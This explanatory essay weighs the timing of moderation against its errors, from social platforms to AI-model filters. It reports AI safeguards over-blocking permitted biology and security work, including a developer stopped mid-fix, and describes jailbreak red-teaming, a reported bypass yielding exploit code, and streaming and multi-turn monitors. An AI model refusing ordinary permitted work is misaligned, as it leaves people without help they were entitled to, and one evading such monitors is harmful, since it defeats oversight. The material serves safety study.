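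Short deadlines can also make decisions worse because moderators have less time to check the context and the relevant country's law. If the law fines a platform for missing illegal posts but not for deleting legal ones, the platform's break-even probability also falls, which gives it a reason to delete posts that are probably legal.

France's Constitutional Council struck down a similar law, the Loi Avia, in 2020. It objected that it is often hard to tell whether content is unlawful, and that the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge to rule.

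There is little evidence on how often deadlines cause wrongful removals. Truong and colleagues use data from the Future of Free Speech project on comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden during two weeks in 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal. The share was highest in Germany, where the 24-hour rule still applied, which is consistent with the worry that deadlines lead to excessive removal. But some people delete their own comments, and platforms also remove legal comments that break their rules, so the figures don't show how many deletions the deadline caused.

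Truong and colleagues recommend removing only obvious cases immediately. For the rest, a platform could show the post to fewer people while someone reviews it. This is a partial version of the hold in the earlier calculation, and the reviewer's speed matters less because less harm happens during the review.

### Checking edits before readers see them

When posts are reviewed before publication, moderators don't have to catch harmful ones while they spread, but contributors have to wait. The 17 Wikipedia editions that Tran and colleagues studied use FlaggedRevs, a system that divides editors into trusted and untrusted. On German Wikipedia, an account becomes trusted automatically after 300 edits and 30 comments. Trusted editors' changes appear at once, while other changes go into a queue, and readers see the last approved version until a volunteer has reviewed the new one.

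Tran and colleagues compared the 12 months before each edition switched the system on with the 12 months after, allowing for the trend in each edition. They counted an edit as poor if another editor later reversed it. The editions adopted the system at different times, so an unrelated event is less likely to explain the results.

The number of poor edits that readers could see fell sharply as soon as the system started. It dropped by about 1.8 standard deviations (a measure of how much the monthly count normally varies) for edits by people without accounts and for those by first-time account holders. For edits by all editors, including the trusted ones whose work skipped the queue, it dropped by about 1.3 standard deviations.

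The effects on participation were much smaller. Edits by people without accounts fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, but Tran and colleagues don't treat this as firm evidence because they ran many tests and some would show an effect by chance. First-time account holders edited about as much as before. About two-thirds of registered newcomers whose first edit never appeared came back to edit again, and the system reduced that share by only about 2%. The study could have missed modest effects, since it had an 80% chance of detecting an immediate change of 0.4 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

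Contributors did not learn to make better edits, although some supporters of advance review had hoped they would. The share of edits that others reversed stayed about the same. One reason may be that FlaggedRevs does not tell editors whether a reviewer has accepted or rejected their work. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result from two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. A platform that wants people to behave differently may need to address them directly, for example with a prompt before they post or a strike against their account.

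Advance review also needs enough reviewers. On German Wikipedia, which had almost 20,000 reviewers, the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. On Russian Wikipedia, which had about 2,400, it was more than 13 days. In 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stopped new editions from adopting FlaggedRevs because of technical problems and the staff time it took.

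This kind of hold is easy to justify for an encyclopaedia, because a correction to an article is usually just as useful two hours later, while a reply in a live conversation may be useless by then. Wikipedia also saves effort by queuing only untrusted editors' work, where poor edits are more common, so each hour of review catches more of them.

### Meta's move from scanning to user reports

In January 2025 Meta moved in the opposite direction by narrowing the focus of its filters. They had scanned Facebook and Instagram for any breach of the rules, but now concentrate on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*). For less severe violations, Meta relies on someone reporting the post. It also made its filters require more confidence before they delete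 anything. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called this a trade-off and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but that fewer innocent people would lose posts and accounts (transcript in Tech Policy Press, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*).

Meta made an exception for teenagers. It still hides bullying and some other harmful content from them without waiting for a report, even when it waits for one before acting on the same post for adults.

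Meta had good reason to worry about mistakes. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals were wrong, not counting large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that mistakes in the United States had halved, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall at more than 75%. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) was the first to give global precision, the share of removals that were correct, which was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. A software bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025, according to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The latest figures in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), for the end of June 2026, are about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

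Much of the improvement seems to come from removing less. If the share of removals that were mistakes fell by at most half, from 20% to about 10%, while the number of mistakes fell by 75%, then total removals fell by at least half. This is a rough estimate because it combines American and global figures. Precision also doesn't count the harmful posts that Meta leaves up, so a filter that deleted only the most blatant posts would score very well.

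Prevalence is the relevant measure for missed posts. It is Meta's estimate, from labelled samples, of the share of viewed content that breaks the rules. In the first quarter of 2025, prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. On Facebook, it rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% for bullying and harassment, and changed more for violent and graphic content.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation of the change |
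|---|---:|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence in the last row is about three times what it was before the change, but nobody can tell how much of the increase the change caused, because Meta also altered its labelling in 2025 and planned to use AI in the measurements from the following report. The fall at the end of 2025 may be more informative, because Meta attributes it to adjustments in its automated detection. In the first half of 2026, Meta also credited language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. By Meta's account, then, automated scanning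 affects how much harmful material people see.

Critics doubted Meta's prevalence figures from the start. The digital rights group SMEX argues that Meta measured prevalence after January 2025 against looser rules, so some posts that would once have counted as violations no longer did. This is a serious problem for the hate speech figures, because Meta rewrote its hate speech rules. SMEX also argues that prevalence looks low because the filters now detect less. This is less convincing, because Meta estimates prevalence from samples that reviewers label, and those samples can include harmful posts that the filters missed.

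Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told Ortutay that the company knows most of the harm is done by the time someone has reported a post and a moderator has reviewed it. The Facebook engagement data support his claim, at least for posts that spread quickly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) analysed the announced policy, not its results, and warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily. It asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection would do more harm in some countries than in others, especially during armed conflicts.

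The civil liberties group EFF (2025), however, was encouraged that Meta had recognised how many mistakes automated flagging causes, including the removal of LGBTQ+ content. Meta changed its rules, its thresholds and its reliance on user reports at the same time, so its figures don't show the separate effect of waiting for a report.

### Which harms can wait

A small share of social media posts gets most of the attention, so a platform may do better to measure delay in views than in hours. In the Facebook study, the top 1% of English-language posts collected 58% of all engagement. A platform could publish most posts without review and check a post when its audience starts to grow, or when a model predicts that it will. For spam and clickbait, where each view does a little harm, this would prevent much of the harm and delay few harmless posts. The check would have to finish within minutes,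 because a post can collect half of its engagement in three hours.

Other harms depend on who sees the post rather than how many people do. If someone publishes a woman's home address, she may be in danger as soon as her stalker reads it. Deleting the post later limits further copies, but the stalker still has the address. These cases justify a check before publication, even if it delays some harmless posts.

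Events outside the platform determine when it is too late to prevent harm by removing incitement to violence. Meta classed the UK as a high-risk location on 6 August 2024, during the riots there. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* concluded that this was too late. The three posts it reviewed, which all advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims, were already online.

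Waiting for user reports works only if someone recognises the harm and reports it. In Truong and colleagues' data, TikTok took an average of 4 days to remove harassment but 54 days to remove fraud. This may be partly because people know when someone is harassing them, while a fraud succeeds because its victims don't notice it. Fraud therefore needs active detection even though the harm may build up over weeks. Meta, which kept its automated scanning for scams, reports that it removed 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained.

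An AI model's answer usually has one reader, who asked for it and may read it within seconds, so deleting it later doesn't protect other readers. If the information itself is dangerous, the safeguard has to act before the model answers or while it is still writing. If the user is drafting a scam to send to thousands of people, the harm comes later, and suspending the account the next day may still prevent most of it.

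## Blocking requests before the model answers

Banning a user after the model has answered leaves them with the answer. If a model explains how to make a dangerous pathogen, the user can copy the explanation in seconds and use it months later, when the operator can neither see nor stop them. The possible harm is also enormous. If blocking an innocent question does 1 unit of harm and an attack would do a million, blocking is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above about one in a million, even if almost everyone blocked is innocent.

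Anthropic applies this argument mainly to weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones, and to serious cyberattacks. The argument's strength depends on what the model can do, since a model that only repeats textbooks adds little danger. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The company's tests suggest the model could give malicious users capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

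Waiting for more evidence may not help much in these fields, because useful and dangerous work look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of snake venom that sharply lower blood pressure. A weapons developer can describe their work in the same terms as a vaccine researcher, so the operator learns little from each further message and the detection delay is long.

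### How the filters work

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about which content is allowed. Anthropic uses the rules to produce artificial examples of allowed and forbidden content, and trains a smaller AI model to tell them apart. To change what the filter blocks, the company rewrites the rules, produces new examples and retrains the model.

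Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An input classifier checked the user's request, and an output classifier checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

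In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of filters with a single one that reads the request and answer together, because an answer is often easier to judge next to the question that prompted it. The single filter was more accurate but cost 50% more. To save money, they put a cheap filter in front of it so that only suspicious exchanges reach the expensive one, much like Claude Code's two-stage check.

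The third change meant the first check needed almost no extra computation. While a model writes, it produces internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. In the paper's worked example, this takes about 20,000 times fewer operations than a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide. This works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

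Anthropic tested each design by paying people to try to get past it and obtain answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons of mass destruction. In the table, a serious failure is a method that got answers to more than five of these questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Computing use is relative to the first row.

| Design | Computing cost | Queries refused in normal use | Serious failures found |
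|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One filter for request and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The final design clearly uses much less compute than the old one, but it reduced refusals by less than the published comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of queries, so most of the fall came from something other than the new design. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

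The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. At the old design's failure rate, testers would have found about four serious failures in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found methods that worked on most questions against the third design in the table.

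A filter like this can force an attacker to fail many times before getting through. The operator can use those failed attempts to find and ban the account. Blocking therefore works better when the operator also watches for patterns afterwards, and Anthropic does both.

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, all the refusals could fall on one profession. If virologists send one query in 2,000, a filter that refused all of their queries and nobody else's would have that rate. The probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is some reason for concern.

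### What happened when Fable 5 launched

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all questions about biology, from everyday questions about symptoms and lab results to professional research. A less capable model answered the blocked questions instead. This made each false positive less harmful, but researchers lost the abilities that made the new model worth using.

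Anthropic knew this would happen. It argued that refining the filters first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, while a crude filter let people in other fields use it immediately. This is a good argument for a temporary measure, but it gets weaker the longer the crude filter stays, because the filter holds up more of biologists' work, including medical research that people are waiting for.

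In August Anthropic announced a retrained filter. Staff had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and outside experts, and produced new training examples. In Anthropic's tests, these changes reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%, so by the company's own later standard, most of the original blocks were unnecessary. The 85% doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new filter misses. Anthropic says only that it checked the filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research (work that could be used for good or harm).

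The new filter still blocks much of virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable. The checks also cover everything the model reads, including files, web pages and stored memories. Text that a user never typed can therefore trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Users may have to pay for a request that the biology filter refuses before the model writes anything. Anthropic charges for these requests to discourage coordinated attacks on its filters, but only in the categories with the fewest false positives.

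Fable 5 also had safeguards against some work on building frontier language models, and at launch users couldn't see when these took effect. Fortune (2026) reported sharp criticism from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. Hiding an intervention makes a false positive much more harmful, because users who are unaware of it don't know to rephrase the question, complain or use another model, and may blame their own work or trust a poor answer.

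### Security researchers and developers

In cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". A request that narrowly gets past the filter is therefore still likely to be harmless, because dangerous requests fall further inside the blocked range. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

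Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone until 1 July.

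Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Blocking Fable 5's answer therefore prevented little or no harm. Anthropic still trained a new filter that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

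techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes such a block. A developer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were building. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The developer switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

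This is a single angry account, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is. Anthropic's rules allow anyone to look for flaws in their own code and patch known ones. But a developer often has to show that an attack works before they can know whether a patch stops it, and Anthropic warns that its filters may interrupt this step, known as exploit validation. A filter often can't determine from the text of a request whether the user owns the system.

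A false positive in cybersecurity can also harm people other than the user. If a blocked developer gives up, the flaw stays unfixed and the product's customers are at risk. The same applies to a hospital or a bank. This added harm raises *C*, and with it the break-even probability.

techtipsy adds that criminals simply use models without safeguards. That is a strong objection where those models are good enough for the crime, as they were for the flaws in the Amazon report. It is much weaker where only the most capable models can help.

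### Checking the person instead of the request

If a request looks the same whoever sends it, the operator can try to find out more about the sender. Anthropic did this on a small scale in 2025, letting some users work without the filters after staff manually reviewed their organisation's legitimacy and security practices. It now runs a formal three-tier scheme for security work, the *Cyber Verification Program*.

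| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Breaking into systems with the owner's permission, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

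Verification helps because it lowers the base rate of misuse. Suppose 2% of the people who ask for help with exploits are misusers, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block. Blocking is then the better choice when the probability of misuse is above about 1%, so the operator should block everyone who asks. If verification turns away 90% of the misusers and 10% of everyone else, only about 0.2% of those admitted are misusers, and the operator should help them all. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad, even 0.2% would be too high, which is a reason to keep some blocks for verified users too. Anthropic forbids the mass destruction of data and some other activities in every tier.

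The burden falls on applicants. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations in the Defense tier have to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys. To get Red Team access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Participants generally have to let Anthropic retain their data, although organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models can keep that exemption. Approved users can still be blocked, even when doing work their tier allows.

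techtipsy objected to the ID check, the wait and the data retention, and to the possibility of being refused after all that. A two-day wait is reasonable for a security firm that applies once, but not for someone who has just found a hole in a live product. Operators could reduce this problem by inviting likely applicants to verify themselves before they need access. The tiers also favour established organisations, since an independent researcher can't get Red Team access however good their record is.

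Biologists waited longer for a comparable access route, which Anthropic still described in August as something to develop. Anthropic then worked with the US government on access for life scientists and enrolled the first participants. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted researchers can now apply to use the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program, where data is retained for 30 days by default.

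Credentials are only weak evidence of good intentions in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). This is far from proof that anyone was building a weapon. But most people with the skills to misuse an answer about pathogens would also pass a check of their qualifications, so verification has to be combined with monitoring what they do.

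### Holding back the model

An operator that doesn't trust its filters can withhold the model. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced several such steps there in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as writing that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

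In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with crude filters because it thought that was better than making everyone wait, but it chose to make everyone wait for the next models. Both choices can be right, because the same filter, missing one dangerous request in a thousand, allows more expected harm when the model behind it is more capable. Blocking more topics helps only if the filter reliably recognises them, and does nothing about the requests it misses.

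The pause also burdens people who would never have asked about pathogens or exploits. Its benefit depends partly on other companies, since a misuser can turn to a rival's model if it is equally capable and has weaker filters. Johnson reports that Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will push others to call for a wider halt, but that the company won't stand by while competitors overtake it.

### When to block every time

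With a large enough *H*, the break-even formula would justify blocking almost anything, including a question about a blood test. An operator therefore needs a stricter test before it blocks a kind of request every time, without waiting for evidence about the particular user. Four questions can provide one:

1. Would the answer take a misuser well beyond what they could get from a search engine, a textbook or a weaker model?
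2. Once they have the answer, does the operator lose its last good chance to prevent the harm?
3. Is the harm so large that blocking is worthwhile even among the most trustworthy group the operator can identify?
4. Can the operator define the hazard narrowly enough to leave ordinary work alone?

The first question resembles "capability gain", one of four criteria that Anthropic proposed for judging how serious a failure of its safeguards is. The others are how many kinds of attack the failure helps with, how much effort it takes to turn the failure into an attack, and how easily other people could discover it. The effort also matters for the second question, because others have time to intervene if an attack still needs months of work. But the operator should count that time only if somebody is likely to notice the work.

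Detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous meets all four conditions for blocking when the model knows more than the published literature. Exploit validation doesn't meet the third, because verified defenders need it and are unlikely to misuse it, so the operator should block it only for people it can't verify. A scam letter doesn't meet the first two, since almost any model can write one and the operator can still suspend the account before much of the harm occurs. A question about a blood test meets none of the conditions.

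If a hazard passes the first three questions but fails the fourth, the operator has to choose between a crude block and withholding the model. Fable 5's operator faced this choice with its biology filter at launch. A crude block is easier to defend if the operator tells users about it, sends them to a weaker model and sets a date for narrowing the block.

The answer to the first question can change within months. Once an open-weight model, which anyone can download, gives the same information, the block no longer keeps it from people who would misuse it but still stops other users' requests. The operator should therefore repeat the comparison whenever a capable new open-weight model is released.

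## Watching an answer or a conversation as it develops

A request that gets past the filter can still produce a harmful answer, and a series of requests that each look harmless can add up to something harmful. A safeguard that keeps checking as the text arrives has more evidence than the first request provides. But the user may be reading the same text, so the safeguard has to raise the alarm before the harmful part appears on the screen.

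### Judging an unfinished answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and chat services usually show the text as the model writes it. A streaming monitor, such as Anthropic's first output classifier, checks this text and can stop the answer partway. But the opening of an answer can be misleading. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) quotes an answer that begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and harms local communities, then, after the word "However", offers a step-by-step guide. *FreoStream* (2026) notes the opposite mistake, that monitors without access to the rest of the text often block sensitive but harmless answers.

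Filters trained on complete answers perform poorly on partial ones. Li and colleagues trained one that wrongly flagged 7% of harmless answers when it checked only the complete text, but 37% when it checked after every token. This is partly because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a monitor checks each answer 16 times, and each check has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, it will stop about 8% of harmless answers.

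Li and colleagues therefore built a monitor that learns from individual words. They collected 29,000 requests and answers, had a language model mark the harmful sentences, and labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. Training also penalised the monitor if it found nothing harmful in an answer that a second component, which processed the whole answer, classified as harmful. The largest version flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 2.8% of harmful ones, which made it about as accurate as the best full-answer filters in the study. On average, it needed only the first 18% of a harmful answer to flag it.

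That figure probably overstates how well the method works. Harmful words were spread evenly through the answers in this dataset, so some usually appeared near the start. The monitor also had the user's request, and guessing that harmful requests get harmful answers would have been right 79% of the time. Operators can set the monitor to stop an answer only after finding several harmful words. As Li and colleagues raised that number, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers the monitor caught fell from 99% to 91%.

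Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, looked for the exact point where an answer becomes harmful. They cut each answer after every token and had several models finish it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and a judge model classified the text so far as unsafe, they marked that token as the start of the harm. The resulting monitor raises an alarm after two suspicious tokens in a row. It scored about two points lower than the version that reads complete answers. In 86% of 813 harmful answers, its first alarm fell in the sentence where human annotators thought the harm began. It did worse when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, catching only 67% of those cases within 128 tokens.

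Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a monitor to forecast harm instead. They generated 16 continuations of each fragment and taught the monitor to predict how harmful these were on average. On the same 813 answers, it raised the alarm by the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases, was late in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard's figures were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. An alarm at the end of that sentence counts as on time, but a user who sees the text immediately could already have read the whole sentence.

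Earlier alarms also produce more false positives. When Kavumba and colleagues trained the monitor on the worst continuation instead of the average, it was on time in 95.1% of cases, but it flagged 6.8% of harmless answers that resembled harmful ones, up from 4.5%.

Labelling every token takes a lot of work, and newer monitors are designed to avoid it. *NExT-Guard* (2026) needs no token labels, and *PGuard* (2026) learns from labelled segments and uses the internal states of an existing model. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the text after each sentence, when there is more meaning to judge. Averaged over five benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences. It needed between 5% and 27% of the text, depending on the benchmark. It also flagged 7.4% of safe answers, although the rate in everyday use may be lower because these benchmarks contain many sensitive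 questions.

### Hold, chunk or retract

How much harm an alarm prevents depends on how the service releases the text. The service can hold the whole answer until a check is complete, release it in checked chunks, or show it immediately and retract it if the monitor finds a problem.

Yu and colleagues estimated how much time the checks add. Their answers averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. One check at the end added 36 milliseconds, while pausing the model for a check after every chunk added 576. Letting the model keep writing during each check added only 36, because writing a chunk took longer than checking it. The model wrote chunks faster than they could be checked only at 320 tokens per second, which raised the delay to about 103 milliseconds.

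These figures don't include the time the model takes to write the text. At 40 tokens a second, for example, the same answer takes four seconds. Suppose the harmful part starts at token 81, the beginning of the ninth chunk. The table shows what happens if the monitor detects the harm at the end of that chunk or one chunk later.

| Design | First text appears after | Harmful tokens shown if the alarm is on time | If it is one chunk late |
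|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold the whole answer | 4.04 s | 0 | 0 |
| Release checked chunks | 0.29 s | 0 | 10 |
| Show at once, check each chunk | 0.03 s | 11 | 21 |
| Show at once, check at the end | 0.03 s | 80 | 80 |

Holding and chunking deliver the last word at the same time, but chunking lets the user start reading almost four seconds earlier. The gap grows with the length of the answer. With a 2,000-token answer, the user would wait 50 seconds to start reading under a hold, but still only 0.29 seconds with chunks. Chunking is the better default for most long answers. A hold is justified if a single sentence could do serious damage, or if the harm is recognisable only from the whole answer.

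Retraction is useless against dangerous instructions, because the user can keep a copy. Even in the last row, the harmful text stays on screen for up to two seconds, long enough for a screenshot. Retraction can still spare someone most of an abusive or upsetting passage if the monitor checks the answer as it is written and not just at the end.

Holding back some text also lets the model try again. Zhao and colleagues tested a system that held back 40 tokens. When the monitor raised an alarm, the system had the model rewrite the passage, up to five times. The share of answers that a judge model considered safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and their quality improved too. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or less than two seconds at 40 tokens per second. With this design, a false positive briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it.

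### When one message is too little evidence

Some harm can't be recognised from a single message or answer. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) tests filters on pairs of dialogues that end with the same words, only one of which is harmful. A filter that reads only the last message must get one of each pair wrong. But reading the whole dialogue doesn't always help. In another example from the paper, someone suggests passing an infection to a person they dislike, and a language model judges the conversation harmless because of the safety advice that comes later.

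*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) covers conversations in which each message is acceptable but the conversation as a whole is not. For example, a user may collect harmless facts about someone until the facts together identify that person. The proposed system tracks how far a conversation has moved from its first topic, how much sensitive information it has accumulated, and whether the model has become less likely to refuse.

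Test data can make such systems look more accurate than they are. In CoSafe, an earlier collection of 1,800 conversations, every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless one has a single message, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect score. Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing harmful and harmless conversations of equal length on the same topics.

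Artificial conversations can also be too easy to classify. Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones almost perfectly on Mishra and colleagues' artificial test. When people had written the conversations, it did so in only about 70% of pairs, compared with 92% for the researchers' own system and 99.7% for Qwen3Guard. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports that artificial small talk about cooking and travel inflated its detector's results, so the paper relies on 2,000 real conversations instead.

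Few studies report detection delay as well as accuracy. *CivicShield* (2026), a study of government chatbots, reports both for three kinds of attack. In conversations that escalated gradually, the alarm came on average at turn 4.8 of 11.6, well before the harmful request at turns 9 to 12. In conversations that escalated more slowly, it came at turn 11.7 of 20.6. In short, mixed attacks, it came at turn 4.2 of 6.4, leaving only about two turns to respond. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets label any attempt to obtain forbidden content, while others label only successful attempts. This difference makes delays hard to compare across studies.

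*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) sets the alarm threshold to stop a chosen share of attacks, say 90%, before the user sees an unsafe answer. The method takes a set of example attacks, marks the turn at which each one first produced an unsafe answer, and finds the most lenient threshold that would have stopped the chosen share in time. The paper proves that the system will then stop at least that share of new attacks in time, on average, provided they resemble the examples. As few as 60 examples worked nearly as well as 416. But the guarantee doesn't limit false positives, since a system that ended every conversation immediately would also satisfy it.

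When Zhang and colleagues let the system stop 5% of harmless conversations, it missed 20% of the human-written attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, those rates would produce about 60 false alarms for every true one. With so many false alarms, an alarm is a good reason to examine a conversation more closely, but not to end it.

The system does much better when it can check the model's answer before the user sees it. When it checked only the user's messages, it let a malicious message through in 62% of the same attacks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the model may answer a malicious message harmlessly, but that possibility is also a reason to wait for the answer.

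Including earlier messages sometimes made detection worse. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to check the model's answers with and without the conversation history. With the history, it missed more attacks on five of six datasets, and on one of them the share it missed rose from 23% to 61%. The harmless early messages may have outweighed the harmful answer. Operators should therefore check the latest answer separately, even if they also score the whole conversation.

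### How long suspicion should last

A safeguard can carry evidence forward as a running score, a written summary or a list of earlier alarms. A CUSUM score already falls as a conversation continues harmlessly. Over weeks or months, an operator can also give alarms less weight as they age.

Suppose each alarm adds one point and the total halves every 30 days. A crime novelist who causes a false alarm every 30 days would never exceed two points. Without the halving, the novelist would have 12 after a year. Someone who causes three alarms in a day would have three points, so a threshold of 2.5 would separate the two. But points from misuse spread over several months would also fade, so the threshold could miss it.

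*Magnet* (2026) recommends separating a user's apparent intent from what the user has already obtained. People's intentions change, so grounds for suspicion become less informative over time, but someone who received part of a dangerous procedure last month still has it. A system should therefore keep its record of what the model has provided for longer than its record of why the user seemed suspicious.

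Scores can also build up in harmless conversations. *CivicShield* detected the slowest attacks once the conversation contained enough security vocabulary, but a student revising for a security exam would use the same words. In Mishra and colleagues' test, the program counted names of people and places, so harmless conversations about Marie Curie and Alan Turing could score higher for sensitive information than the harmful ones.

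One remedy is to let users explain themselves. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether models become helpful again after a user who asked an alarming question clarifies that their purpose is harmless. Someone who intends harm can give the same explanation, so it should count for more when the rest of the conversation supports it, and for little when the answer would be dangerous no matter who received it.

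Some misuse is spread across several accounts. The system in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) groups similar conversations from different users and sends only the rare suspicious groups to a language model to examine more closely. It detected more of this misuse, and did so earlier, than a comparable monitor that examined each conversation separately, and it added negligible delay for most traffic. Determined attackers could still hide some of their work.

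Remembering more about users also reduces their privacy. Within one conversation, the safeguard uses text that the model already has, but linking conversations requires the operator to store something about the user or compare them with strangers. OpenAI announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that ChatGPT would get better at recognising risk that emerges over time. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, ChatGPT does this partly with short factual notes from earlier conversations, which OpenAI describes as "narrowly scoped, kept only for a limited time" and used only for serious safety concerns.

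A leaked note could reveal that someone had talked about suicide, whereas a leaked score would reveal much less. But a score is harder to challenge, because it doesn't record what the person supposedly did. If users can't see either one, a single mistake can affect many later conversations. Operators can reduce this risk by giving each entry an expiry date and deleting any entry that a reviewer finds was based on a false alarm.

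## Interrupting an AI agent in the middle of a task

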